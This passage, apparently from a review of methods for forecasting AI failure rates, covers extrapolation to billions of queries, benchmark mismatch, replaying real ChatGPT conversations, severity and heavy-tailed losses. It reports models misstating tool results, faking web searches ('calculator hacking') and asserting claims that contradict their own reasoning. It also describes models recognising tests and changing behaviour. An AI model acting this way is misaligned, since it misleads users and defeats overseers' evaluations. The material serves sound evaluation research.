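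If a model's behaviour on common queries has little to do with its behaviour on rare ones, a better method of extrapolating from the small test will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. During training they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, measure the forecast error, and adjust the model to reduce it. In the password game, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer.

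An early attempt at training ruined the models, and their replies were mostly asterisks. A gentler version left the model almost unchanged and reduced the squared error about threefold on the toxic WildChat prompts. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters. Training a model to do well on a risk score can also make the score less informative, because the model may learn to fail in ways that the score doesn't measure.

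### Different inputs, persistent users and updated models

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test queries only from the mildest kind of prompt in the password game, the typical error rose from a factor of more than 50 to about 5,000, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ greatly in their worst cases at a large enough scale.

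A developer can allow for some of this difference if it knows an upper limit on how large the difference could be. If queries above any high score are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the developer can make the forecast for ten times as many queries. In the worked example, this raises the figure for 100,000 queries from 2 percent to about 5 percent. But the developer would need evidence for the limit, which the small test can't provide.

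The assumption also excludes users who learn from the model's replies. The simulated adversaries wrote all their queries in advance, whereas a real one can reword a request after each refusal. People also share prompts that work. If the riskiest query has a 2 percent elicitation probability, it adds 0.02 to the expected number of failures when one person sends it once, and 2,000 when 100,000 people copy it from a forum and each send it once. Forecasting the number of failures therefore requires knowing how prompts spread, which the slope of the line does not measure.

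Each forecast also applies to one fixed model. In the tests on toxic prompts, the forecast for the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family was too low by a factor of 55, for the next largest by a factor of 5, and for the largest by a factor of 246. The errors showed no consistent trend even within one family, so a developer can't assume a method that worked on its last model will work on the next. The developer would have to measure the elicitation probabilities again after each update.

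### From 90,000 queries to a billion

Jones and colleagues' experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. They still suggest that forecasting for billions of queries "only requires slightly more extrapolation" on a plot with logarithmic axes. Each tenfold increase takes up the same short distance on such a plot, but the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 queries cover only one tenfold range, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Reaching 90,000 queries extends the line by about two more tenfold ranges, and reaching a billion extends it by six.

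The effect of an error in the slope grows in proportion to how far the line is extended, and a curve too slight to see over two tenfold steps can be large over six. The results up to 90,000 queries can't rule out such a curve. Worst-query risk may not reveal the problem either, because a probability can't exceed 1, so at a billion queries a forecast close to 1 might be right even if the line is badly wrong. The forecast of how many queries are that dangerous could still be wrong by a factor of millions.

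The researchers did not test larger deployments because generating millions of queries would have cost too much. A company that already has records of billions of real messages could avoid part of that cost. Calculating the probability of a fixed sentence takes one pass through the model per message, so the company could check a forecast from 1,000 messages against a random sample of several million. A billion messages would still be more than 100 times larger than that sample, but the check would show whether the line stays straight well beyond 90,000 queries.

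Other researchers are trying to avoid extrapolation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RareTrap, which directly estimates the probability that a prompt leads to a severe behaviour, without access to the model's internals. The estimate applies to a distribution of prompts that the evaluator has to define in advance, so how well it predicts total harm depends on how closely real prompts follow that distribution.

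Jones and colleagues also propose continuing to forecast after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among real queries, refit the line as use grows, and estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Each forecast would then extrapolate only a little, and the data would come from actual users. This works better for a gradual release than for an update that reaches every user at once, because the first billion queries may arrive before the developer has refitted the line.

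## Whether the tested inputs resemble real use

Confidence bounds, importance sampling and extrapolation all estimate the failure rate for the inputs the evaluator sampled. If users send different inputs, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless the evaluator can show how the two sets are related.

Kaur gives a counterexample in which every failure happens on one kind of input that is rare in the test but common in use, for example, messages in a particular language. If one test prompt in 100,000 is in that language, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of containing none. The evaluator would then see no failures and correctly conclude that the failure rate on prompts from this source is below 0.03 percent. But if one real message in ten is in that language, the model fails on 10 percent of messages, or 100 million times a day at a billion uses a day. Adding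 prompts from the same source would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate on that source, but not of the rate in real use.

An evaluator can connect the two rates by assuming that no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in the test. Let T(x) be the share of test inputs of kind x, D(x) the share of real inputs of that kind, and f(x) the model's failure rate on them. Then

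failure rate in use = Σ D(x) f(x) ≤ c × Σ T(x) f(x) = c × failure rate in the test.

No failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57 percent on the failure rate for the test. If c is 10, the bound for real use is 5.7 percent. If c is 175 or more, the bound is about 100 percent, which is useless. If the test source lacks some kind of input that people send, no value of c is large enough.

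The mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is. Test designers often deliberately choose prompts that are likely to cause failures, so the failure rate on those prompts can be far above the rate in real use.

### How far two benchmarks are from ordinary queries

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. The comparison used two measures of similarity. The first was how many distinctive words two texts share, and the second was how close they are in meaning, as judged by a small neural network. The benchmark prompts' average similarity to one another was 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the real queries was about a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

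The comparison shows that these benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, and their designers never intended them to. Part of the gap probably arises because ordinary queries are so varied. A collection that covers cooking, programming and homework would have low average similarity to almost any narrow set of prompts, even one drawn from the collection itself. Angell and colleagues also found, when they reworded requests, that similar wording doesn't guarantee similar failure rates.

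Kaur points out that a deployed model receives attacks as well as ordinary queries. Some people try to jailbreak it using translation, codes or role play. A benchmark of harmful requests could resemble these attacks even if it differs greatly from ordinary queries, and comparing it only with ordinary queries cannot show whether it does. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the existing benchmarks. Ordinary queries matter most for bad medical advice, while attacks probably matter more for help with weapons.

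### Weighting failures by how common each request is

Most benchmarks make little attempt to match real use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81 percent test only for predefined risks, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks, 79 percent reduce safety to pass or fail, 89 percent use a fixed set of data, and 68 percent test single exchanges instead of longer conversations. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* and found that each had a significant risk of misleading its users in at least one of five respects, one of which was how comprehensive it is.

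Yu and colleagues propose a partial remedy for the mismatch with real use. They take a model's failure rate for each category of request and multiply it by the share of real messages in that category:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real messages.

They apply this to published refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and take the shares from WildChat. The table shows the calculation for Claude 3 Haiku.

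| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of WildChat messages | Estimated failures per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The model refuses requests for sexual content and requests for violence and extremism at similar rates, but it would fail nearly ten times as often on sexual content because users ask for it much more often.

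Yu and colleagues write that the weighting preserves the ranking of models, but this is true only within each category, not for the total. Claude 3 Opus does better on a plain average of the four categories, refusing 85.1 percent of requests compared with 82.9 percent for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B does better with the weights. It would fail on about 1.4 percent of all messages, compared with about 2.0 percent for Claude 3 Opus, because it refused more of the requests for sexual content.

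The estimates are rough. The WildChat conversations come from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats, and they may have asked for sexual content more often than other users do. The requests in a benchmark category may also be harder or easier to refuse than real requests in that category. The weighting also counts all failures equally, regardless of severity.

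The same researchers also show how much a chatbot's reach can matter. They tested how well chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, including some who had injured themselves in a suicide attempt. In those scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5 percent of the time. But the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59 percent and Claude's at 3 percent, so they estimated 46,200 interactions a month for OpenAI's model and 2,300 for Anthropic's. These estimates rely on surveys and assumptions about how often teenagers use chatbots, not counts of real conversations.

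### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer that keeps records of real conversations can avoid estimating the share of each category. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that tests a new model on conversations people have already had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

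1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of failure, then grade them for all the known kinds. The share of replies that fail is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

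The test inputs then differ from future ones only as much as past conversations differ from future conversations.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing details that could identify users. The conversations were with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in the versions that write out their reasoning before they reply. Another OpenAI model graded the replies for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were kinds of unsafe content, such as hate speech or help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model had not.

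The researchers publicly registered three hypotheses and their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at how the model behaved in use. They revised the forecasts once, after the model's release but before seeing the results. The first hypothesis was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each failure rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The second was that they would be more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models fail. The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003 percent of replies.

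### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it seems because the actual rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, and failures that were common in one model tended to be common in the next. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation with the actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

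The results therefore did not support the first hypothesis. The forecasts were more accurate than the previous rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on the overall score. They helped more in the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, with a smaller error than the previous rate in 8 of them. However, a developer finds out which rates have changed only after release.

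The forecasts were better than the adversarial prompts at predicting whether unsafe content would become more or less common. Among changes of at least 1.5-fold, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, and the adversarial prompts did so in 7. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the forecasts were right in 20 of 27 cases and the adversarial prompts in 16.

Three of the six errors from the adversarial prompts concerned extremism. All four models had a failure rate of 0.0 percent on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. In real use, the rate rose about 18-fold, then fell by more than half, then rose almost sixfold. The early rates were 2 per 100,000 or lower and probably rest on very few cases, but the test could not have detected a change of any size. If these three errors are counted as no prediction instead of a wrong one, the score is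 9 out of 10 for the simulation and 7 out of 10 for the adversarial prompts.

The evidence for the second hypothesis is also limited. The simulation gave more accurate rates than the adversarial prompts in 6 of 9 categories, and the overall difference was barely statistically significant. But the researchers corrected errors in their data after seeing the results, so they do not treat the result as confirmation.

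The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of failure | Previous model in use | Forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting facts as true when its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
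| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21. At a billion replies a day, a developer would have expected 17,000 cases and seen 352,000. Assuming the same rate as the previous model would have given a better estimate, though still too low by a factor of three.

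To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own real conversations. Because the inputs were the same, any remaining difference had to come from the test software. That difference explained most of the largest errors. If the test software had matched the real product perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers say they have since corrected what they suspect was the main problem, but testing the correction would require a new set of forecasts.

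For failures this common, even old conversations were fairly useful. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts using 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent conversations, and they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time. Outside researchers could therefore make rough forecasts for common failures without a company's private data, though nobody has shown that WildChat works as well for models from other developers.

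Agents are harder to test in this way because their next step depends on what their tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model then compared a real session with a simulated one and judged which was real. With only a basic imitation, it chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool use and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce. A better judge might detect differences that this model missed.

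### What a million conversations can miss

A representative sample contains rare failures only as often as they occur in use. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. It has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations, but would happen about 100 times in a billion real ones. The researchers suggest a form of importance sampling that favours risky conversations. They add that this would not help with dangers that arise only from a new model's new abilities, since old conversations may never require those abilities.

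The study's third hypothesis shows how common a new kind of failure could be without anyone noticing. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations for failures outside their 20 categories and found no new kind. They assumed that the search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5 percent, each kind could have at most a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A failure needs an expected 20 cases in the sample to meet that condition, which gives a threshold of

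20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.00286 percent.

A new failure just below the threshold could therefore happen nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies. The real number could be higher, because the search may miss failures that do appear ten times. The main evidence that the search works comes from a test on older data, where it found calculator hacking, the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in these ChatGPT models. They describe this evidence as limited because calculator hacking was relatively common.

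The sample also excludes ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, the coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, and everyone who does not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who plan to do something harmful have a reason to use Temporary Chats or refuse that permission, so the sample may contain too few of them. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 may not hold for any of these excluded groups.

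For the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, so the choice of weeks can affect a forecast as much as the choice of model. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the product's instructions. The method also tests only one reply at a time, so it may miss what happens when a user reacts to the new model's answer and continues the conversation. Early experiments with several replies did not improve the estimates.

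OpenAI is also assessing its own products. Its employees chose the categories, one of its models graded the replies, and nobody outside the company can repeat the main analysis because the data is private. The public registration makes selective reporting harder, and the researchers published both the failure of their first hypothesis and the 21-fold error. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests, which are better suited to rare dangers.

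### Models that can recognise a test

A test made of realistic requests can still misrepresent real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because the model may have learned different responses to exam-like and ordinary situations. Researchers call a model's ability or tendency to notice tests "evaluation awareness".

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved schoolwork or people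 trying out what the model could do.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is in one while working. So the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They found such statements in 26.8 percent of trials across a group of fifteen tests for covert misbehaviour, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of simulated ones. The 26.8 percent figure comes mostly from one test, where the rate was 43.7 percent. Eight of the other tests had no such statements.

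Reasoning about how someone might monitor or grade the work was more common, appearing in 62 percent of trials in the same group of tests and 0.12 percent of real conversations. Another model rated how much this reasoning affected decisions, from 0 to 100, and the average was about 50 in the tests and less than 0.1 in real use.

The effect on a pass rate depends on how many trials the model recognises and how much its behaviour changes. If it recognises a share g of the trials, the measured failure rate is

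g × (failure rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − g) × (failure rate when it does not).

When g is close to 1, the result contains almost no information about the failure rate when the model does not recognise a test, which is the rate that matters most for real use. If a model passes all 520 trials of a test but recognises 98.9 percent of them, only about six trials provide evidence about that rate. Six trials without a failure give a 95 percent upper bound of 39 percent, compared with 0.57 percent if all 520 counted. If the model recognises only 5.1 percent of the trials, as in the simulation, the bound is about 0.61 percent.

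In this worst case, the evaluator can infer nothing about behaviour elsewhere from good behaviour during recognised tests. If the model behaves the same in both situations, the original bound still holds. The test can also overstate the failure rate, because a model that treats a scenario as unreal may do things that it would not do in real use. A developer therefore cannot correct the score by assuming that the true failure rate is always higher.

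Replaying real conversations removes most of the obvious clues that a model is being tested, but a later model may notice others. For example, an older model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and a new model might recognise that it did not write them. A developer would therefore have to measure again, for each new model, how often it recognises a test.

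## Why a pass rate does not show how large a failure can be

Even with a perfectly representative test and enough trials to measure the failure rate exactly, an evaluator would not know the total harm, because a pass rate contains no information about severity. The argument has three steps:

1. A pass rate depends only on whether each trial failed.
2. Two systems can fail with the same probability on every input and still differ in how much harm their failures do.
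3. Any set of pass/fail results is then equally likely from both systems, so no number of trials can show which of them the evaluator is testing.

Two payment agents might each send money to the wrong account once in 10,000 requests, but one can send at most $100 while the other can send everything in the customer's account. An evaluator who records only whether each payment reached the right account will see the same results from both. In Kaur's terms, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 however long the test is. Enough trials would eventually reveal even a very low failure rate, but they would not reveal the difference between these two agents.

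### Ways to bring severity back in

Evaluators could grade the severity of each failure instead of only counting failures. The judge that Angell and colleagues used did this, but its grades stopped at 1. Any scale with a top grade can't distinguish between failures that receive that grade. Suppose the top grade covers every loss above $1 million, and two systems each have one such loss in every 1,000 failures. If the loss is just over $1 million for the first system and $1 billion for the second, it adds about $1,000 to the first system's average severity and $1 million to the second's, but both losses receive the same grade.

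Evaluators can also estimate severity by reading the failed replies, checking what an agent has permission to do, or looking up how much harm similar mistakes have caused. This is a good answer to the argument, but the conclusion about total harm is then only as reliable as that evidence. If a system passes every test, there are also no failed replies to read.

A test can bound the expected harm if there is a limit on how much harm each failure can do. If no failure can do more than M units of harm, the expected harm per use is at most p × M, where p is the failure rate. Suppose a refund agent can pay out at most $500, and a representative test of 520 requests finds no failures. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.57 percent, which gives an upper bound of about $2.90 on the expected loss per request. Halving the payout limit would lower this bound about as much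 as doubling the number of requests tested without a failure.

For the most serious dangers, the only certain limit on the number of deaths is the world's population. Multiplying 0.57 percent by 8 billion people gives a bound of about 46 million deaths per use, which is too high to be useful.

### Heavy-tailed losses and the tail index

How much the missing information matters depends on how unequal the losses are. The standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the largest losses dominate the total, is the Pareto distribution. The chance that a failure's severity S exceeds x is

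P(S > x) = (m/x)^α for x ≥ m.

Here m is the smallest possible severity, and the tail index α sets how fast the probability of larger losses falls. A lower α means a heavier tail. When α is 1.2, a loss ten times as large is about 16 times as rare. The mean is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

The table compares three systems that each fail 1,000 times with a mean severity of 1. In the exponential distribution, the probability that a failure exceeds a given severity falls by the same factor with each extra unit of severity. The "typical largest loss" is the severity that one failure in 1,000 exceeds on average. When every loss is the same, it is 1.

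| Distribution of severity | Typical largest loss | Share of expected harm from the worst 4% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 4% |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 17% |
| Pareto, index 1.2 | 53 | 58% |

The expected total harm is 1,000 in every row, and all three systems could have the same pass rate.

If losses follow a Pareto distribution, an evaluator who measured the severity of every failure and averaged the results would usually get too low a figure. Much of the true mean comes from losses so rare that most samples contain none of them, while the few samples that contain one have averages far above the mean. For a Pareto index α between 1 and 2, the probability that a sample's average falls below the true mean approaches 1/α as the sample grows, which is 83 percent when α is 1.2.

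If the index α is 1 or lower, the mean is infinite and the formula N × p × s gives no usable figure. The typical total is still finite, but it grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α), where n is the number of failures. With an index of 0.8, ten times as many failures produce about 18 times the typical total harm (10^1.25), because the largest losses dominate the total and more failures mean more chances of a very large one. Typical total harm could therefore rise about 18-fold when the number of users rises tenfold, even if the failure rate stays the same.

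This holds only while the losses stay well below any cap. If losses start at $1, follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.8, and cannot exceed $1 trillion, their mean is finite, at about $1,250 per failure. But the average loss over the first 1,000 failures would usually be below $100, and total harm would grow faster than the number of failures until the system had failed a few billion times.

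### Pandemics as a worked case

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied pandemics, where losses are capped but heavy-tailed. They collected estimated death tolls for 72 epidemics and pandemics from 429 BC to 2020, each with more than 1,000 victims. The average was 4.9 million deaths and the median was 76,000.

If the mean number of deaths per outbreak is finite, the worst outbreak's share of all deaths should shrink towards zero as the number of outbreaks grows. The share did not shrink in the data, which suggested an infinite mean. But a disease cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true mean has to be finite.

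Their solution was to stretch the scale so that the cap moves to infinity. They converted each death toll Y to

Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)],

where L is a lower limit and H is the world's population, 7.7 billion at the time. This barely changes the tolls in the historical record. The Black Death's 137.5 million becomes about 138.7 million. A toll of half the world's population would become 5.3 billion instead of 3.85 billion, and Z goes to infinity as Y approaches H. They then fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the converted tolls above 200,000 and converted the result back to get a finite mean.

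The fitted tail index was about 0.62. (Cirillo and Taleb report its reciprocal, 1.62, where a higher number means a heavier tail.) For events with more than 200,000 deaths, the method gave a mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a simple average of 13.9 million. For all 72 events, it gave a mean of 7 million, compared with a simple average of 4.9 million.

The fit uses only about 25 events, and the estimate of 1.62 has a standard error of 0.52, so the true index could be above 1, as Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge. Their conclusion held when they changed every toll at random by up to 20 percent and, separately, when they removed up to seven events. But these checks can't test the assumption behind the higher mean, which is that the same curve continues from the Black Death to tolls 56 times as large, where there are no data.

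### What incident records measure

Some writers assume that harm from AI has a similar distribution. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes the risk as fat-tailed and cites Cirillo and Taleb on how good average performance can hide rare, severe failures. Navaie also concedes that the field lacks the base rates an actuary would use. Data on diseases can show that such a tail is possible, but not that AI failures have one.

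Records of AI incidents are the most obvious source of direct evidence. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that takes reports from existing databases, classifies them and rates how severe the harm was. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, introduced the tool as a proof of concept that uses a language model to read the reports and assign the ratings. TIME reported that the approach had not yet been fully validated.

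Even perfectly accurate ratings would not give a tail index, which measures how fast the probability of larger losses falls. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the tracker, with 30 severity ratings for each, and treats the ratings as ordinal. This means that a 4 is worse than a 2, but it may be twice as bad or a million times as bad. Estimating a tail index requires amounts, such as dollars or deaths.

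Analysts sometimes replace the categories with numerical weights. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) did this for incidents involving autonomous vehicles from 2014 to 2025. It rated 96 percent of them negligible or minor and only three "Substantial", a category with a weight of 10. The severity-weighted total rose over time, but the trend was not significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.078). The paper suggests that incidents may be becoming more serious, but notes that the analysis has little power to detect such a shift because so many incidents are minor. If the weight were 1,000 instead of 10, those three incidents would make up far more of the total, and the data cannot show which weight is right.

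The records also leave out many incidents, and the AI Incident Database (2026) describes its own collection as a fraction of an underreported reality. These omissions bias the estimated tail index if the chance of a report depends on severity, and a newspaper is more likely to cover a death than a wrong refund. If that chance rises with the square root of the severity, losses with a true index of 1.7 will appear to have an index of 1.2. Companies that settle their largest losses privately would bias the estimate upward.

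Insurance claims would measure losses in dollars, but insurers have few claims involving AI agents so far. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to price insurance for AI agents, therefore uses scenarios to estimate losses. It compares them with 10,037 public cyber incidents, all but one of which involve at least one of the paper's types of loss. This shows that the scenarios describe kinds of loss that occur. The paper does not use the cyber records to estimate how often AI agents will cause such losses.

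### The insurers' case for thickening tails

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case that the largest AI losses are growing. It first reports that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent between 2023 and 2025, because an index of incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew by about 350 percent a year. This result held in nearly every check that removed one or two data sources, but the incident index combines lawsuits, banned accounts, news reports and companies' reports of harmful content, which measure different things.

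The report's evidence on severity is a series of cases. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline later had to honour it. In 2025, a solar company sued Google over false statements in its AI search feature that, according to the report, cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since filed wrongful-death suits that could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. The report also cites recent models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. These models are evidence of the harm a failure could cause, but not of a loss that has occurred.

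The cases might show a thickening tail, but they would also look like this if the distribution of losses had stayed the same, because more incidents give more chances of a very large loss. The incident index rose 3.8-fold over the two years, and with a constant Pareto index of 1.2, that alone would roughly triple the typical largest loss. The jump from a refund to tens of millions is much bigger, but it compares two cases chosen for the report, and some of the larger figures come from undecided lawsuits. The appendix on incidents and usage states that its result does not address the distribution of losses.

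Several contributors to the report also have a commercial interest in its conclusions. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the indices, and others work for insurers and brokers, including QBE, Generali and Aon. They would benefit if readers decided that AI risk was serious enough to insure and manageable enough for insurers to cover. But the contributors also include academics and employees of AI developers, and the report says that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim. The argument about thickening tails partly goes against the insurers' interest, since heavy tails would make their business harder to run. The report claims only that losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody makes much effort to control the largest ones.

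### Models and scenarios that supply a tail

Without loss data, some researchers ask what mechanism would produce a heavy tail. Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes an AI system that is safe until some quantity, such as its computing power or the intensity of attacks on it, passes a critical threshold. The system then jumps to a new state and causes a loss. Perrier argues that losses near such a threshold can follow a Pareto-like distribution.

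Whether the losses past a threshold have a heavy tail depends on the assumptions about the jump. Let d be the distance past the threshold, and suppose the loss is d². If d has an exponential distribution, the chance of a loss above x falls much faster than under any Pareto distribution. If d has a Pareto distribution with an index of 2.4, the losses have a heavy tail with an index of 1.2, but d already had a heavy tail. If the loss is instead 1/d, which is largest just past the threshold, it has a heavy tail even when d has an ordinary distribution such as the exponential. The chance of a loss above x is then roughly proportional to 1/x, which is a tail index of 1.

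Perrier's proof does not distinguish between these cases. It assumes that the largest losses occur closer and closer to the threshold, then uses an example in which they occur further and further from it. Perrier calls the example a toy model, notes that data on AI risk is scarce, and does not fit the model to any real system.

Perrier's *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) is more explicit about adding a heavy tail. To model a warehouse robot controlled by AI, it starts with a distribution fitted to ordinary robots and adds a small probability of an extreme failure, whose severity is drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose that probability and the weight of the tail, then revise both as data arrive. This is a reasonable way to record what experts believe, but an analyst could not cite the resulting heavy tail as evidence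 that one exists.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to estimate losses from events that have never happened. One team writes detailed scenarios of catastrophes, and insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and the teams repeat the process. The paper models the insurers' role on the US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium.

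The calculation adds up the losses from separate events, as the formula for total harm does. In the simplest version, the losses follow an exponential distribution, so no single loss is likely to dominate the total. A Pareto distribution with the same mean would give a far larger expected worst loss, as in the table above.

Carpenter and colleagues want to avoid what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Their approach does so because the underwriters can price an event that has not happened. Carpenter and colleagues also expect it to correct exaggerated fears, since a writer who has to explain every step of a catastrophe may find it less plausible than it first seemed. But the severities are still judgements, and there may be no later event to check them against.

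### The case for doubting heavy tails

Sceptics can fairly object that none of these works estimates a tail index from measured AI losses. The heavy tails come from disease data, expert opinion or a model's assumptions, and most recorded AI incidents are minor. Many AI failures can also do only limited harm. A wrong answer about a tax form usually affects one household, and a car crash rarely kills more than a few people. Cirillo and Taleb put car accidents and falls from ladders among the thin-tailed risks, which they contrast with pandemics.

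A high share of minor incidents is weak evidence for a thin tail. In a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.2, about 96 percent of losses are less than 15 times the smallest possible loss, but the other 4 percent account for 58 percent of the expected loss. An analyst who knew only that 96 percent of incidents were minor could not tell this distribution from a thin-tailed exponential one.

A few hundred well-measured losses would help settle the question. If k losses follow a Pareto distribution exactly, the standard error of the estimated index α is about α/√k. Estimating an index near 1 to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence would therefore take about 400 losses, and more if the distribution only becomes Pareto-like for the largest losses.

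A single tail index for all AI harm would also be misleading. If 999 failures in 1,000 are minor mistakes whose harm is capped, and the harm from the other one follows a Pareto distribution, the mixture has the tail index of the Pareto part. The harm from bad tax advice may have a thin tail, while the harm from help with biological weapons may have a tail like that of pandemics. An evaluator would have to examine the second risk separately, because even a large dataset on the first gives no information about it.

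### Extrapolating from near misses

Since catastrophes are rare, analysts often study near misses. Traffic engineers score near misses by time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. To estimate the risk of crashes, they fit a curve to the smallest scores and extend it to zero, the point of contact.

This requires accurate scores, and the scores are least accurate where they matter most. A position error of 10 centimetres is 10 percent of a one-metre gap but 100 percent of a 10-centimetre gap. In September 2026, Qi (2026), in *Shape without scale*, examined what an analyst can learn from scores with this kind of error. Suppose the density of true scores near zero is

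f(s) ≈ L × s^a,

where the exponent a sets how quickly dangerous encounters thin out near contact, and L sets how common they are. Under Qi's assumptions about the error, which include knowing one feature of its shape, the observed scores determine a. They do not determine L, or the probability of an encounter closer than some fixed danger level.

Qi proves this by constructing two cases that produce the same distribution of observed scores. Every true margin in the second case is three quarters as large as in the first, but the readings rise more steeply with the true margin, which hides the difference. The probability of a dangerous encounter is 1 in 36 in the first case and 4 in 81 in the second, which is 78 percent higher. No amount of data from the same instrument can distinguish the two cases, just as no number of pass/fail trials can distinguish the two payment agents.

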